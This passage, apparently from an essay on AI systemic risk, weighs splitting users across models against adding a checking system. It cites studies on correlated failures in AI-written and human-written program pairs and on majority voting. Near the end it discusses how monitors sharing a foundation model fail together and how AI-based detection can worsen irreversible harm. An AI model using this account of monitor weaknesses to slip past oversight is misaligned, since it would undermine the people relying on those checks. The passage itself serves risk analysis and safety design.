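Dividing users among ten models still leaves each person dependent on one of them. The regulator could instead keep the single model and have a second system check its answers. If the second system catches 90% of the fatal mistakes, a fault kills 100 people instead of 1,000. A fault in one of ten equal models would also kill 100, but with the single model the chance of a fault is still only 1%, so expected deaths fall from ten to one. Individual risks remain equal, and if the price of the second system is left out, this option ranks above each of the others on all four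 views.

The value of using two systems depends on how many mistakes they share. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail on the same input. The programs were written either by 14 AI models or by people before AI assistance was common. The table gives results for one task, deciding whether one number divides the factorial of another, among programs that failed on average once in 100,000 inputs.

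| Pair | Reduction in failures | Share of one program's failures that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI-written programs | 119 times | 0.84% |
| Two human-written programs | 212 times | 0.47% |
| One of each | 407 times | 0.25% |
| Two independent programs, in theory | 100,000 times | 0.001% |

Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one usually worked best across the three tasks that Almeida and colleagues tested, but even then the programs in the table were far from independent. The exact ratios are uncertain because most programs in such reliable groups never failed, and one remaining type of fault can dominate the result. Programmers now often use AI, so new human-written programs may share more mistakes with AI-written ones than the old programs did.

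On another task, more than a fifth of the programs from commercial models failed on 98 of the 99 inputs, possibly because they did not follow the required output format. Human-written programs failed much less often on most of the same inputs. A second AI model would have been a poor fallback for this task, even if a company could have added one cheaply.

These pairs suit a system that can safely stop when its two parts disagree. If the system has to give an answer, the company can use three programs and follow the majority. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three from their 48 programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, because two programs with the same mistake can outvote a correct one.

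The same reasoning applies to techniques for making AI models safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a technique is disproportionately valuable if it fails in different circumstances from the others. The paper recommends more caution in developing and deploying potentially catastrophic systems when all the available techniques are likely to fail together.

Monitors built on the same foundation model have this weakness. As with Kohli's panel of models, adding more of them helps only up to a limit set by the correlation between their errors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reproduces this limit in a simulation and concludes that only monitors with different foundations can remove it. In the same study, using AI to detect trouble eliminated the detectable harm but made irreversible harm 2.7 times as large.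 Using AI for prevention eliminated the irreversible harm. These results come from a model of financial risk, but they are a reason not to rely on detection when the worst damage happens before anyone can respond.

A fallback also needs enough capacity for everyone to use it at once. If the medicine checker shuts down and a million people call their pharmacists on the same day, most will not get through. Almeida and colleagues note that although AI has made additional programs cheap to write, using several different programs has traditionally also required more validation, maintenance and deployment work. At the Environmental Protection Agency's value of about $8 million per life, saving nine expected deaths a year would justify spending up to $72 million a year on the fallback, or $72 per user. Replacing the single model with ten equal ones saves no expected deaths, so of the four views,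 only catastrophe aversion would justify paying for it.
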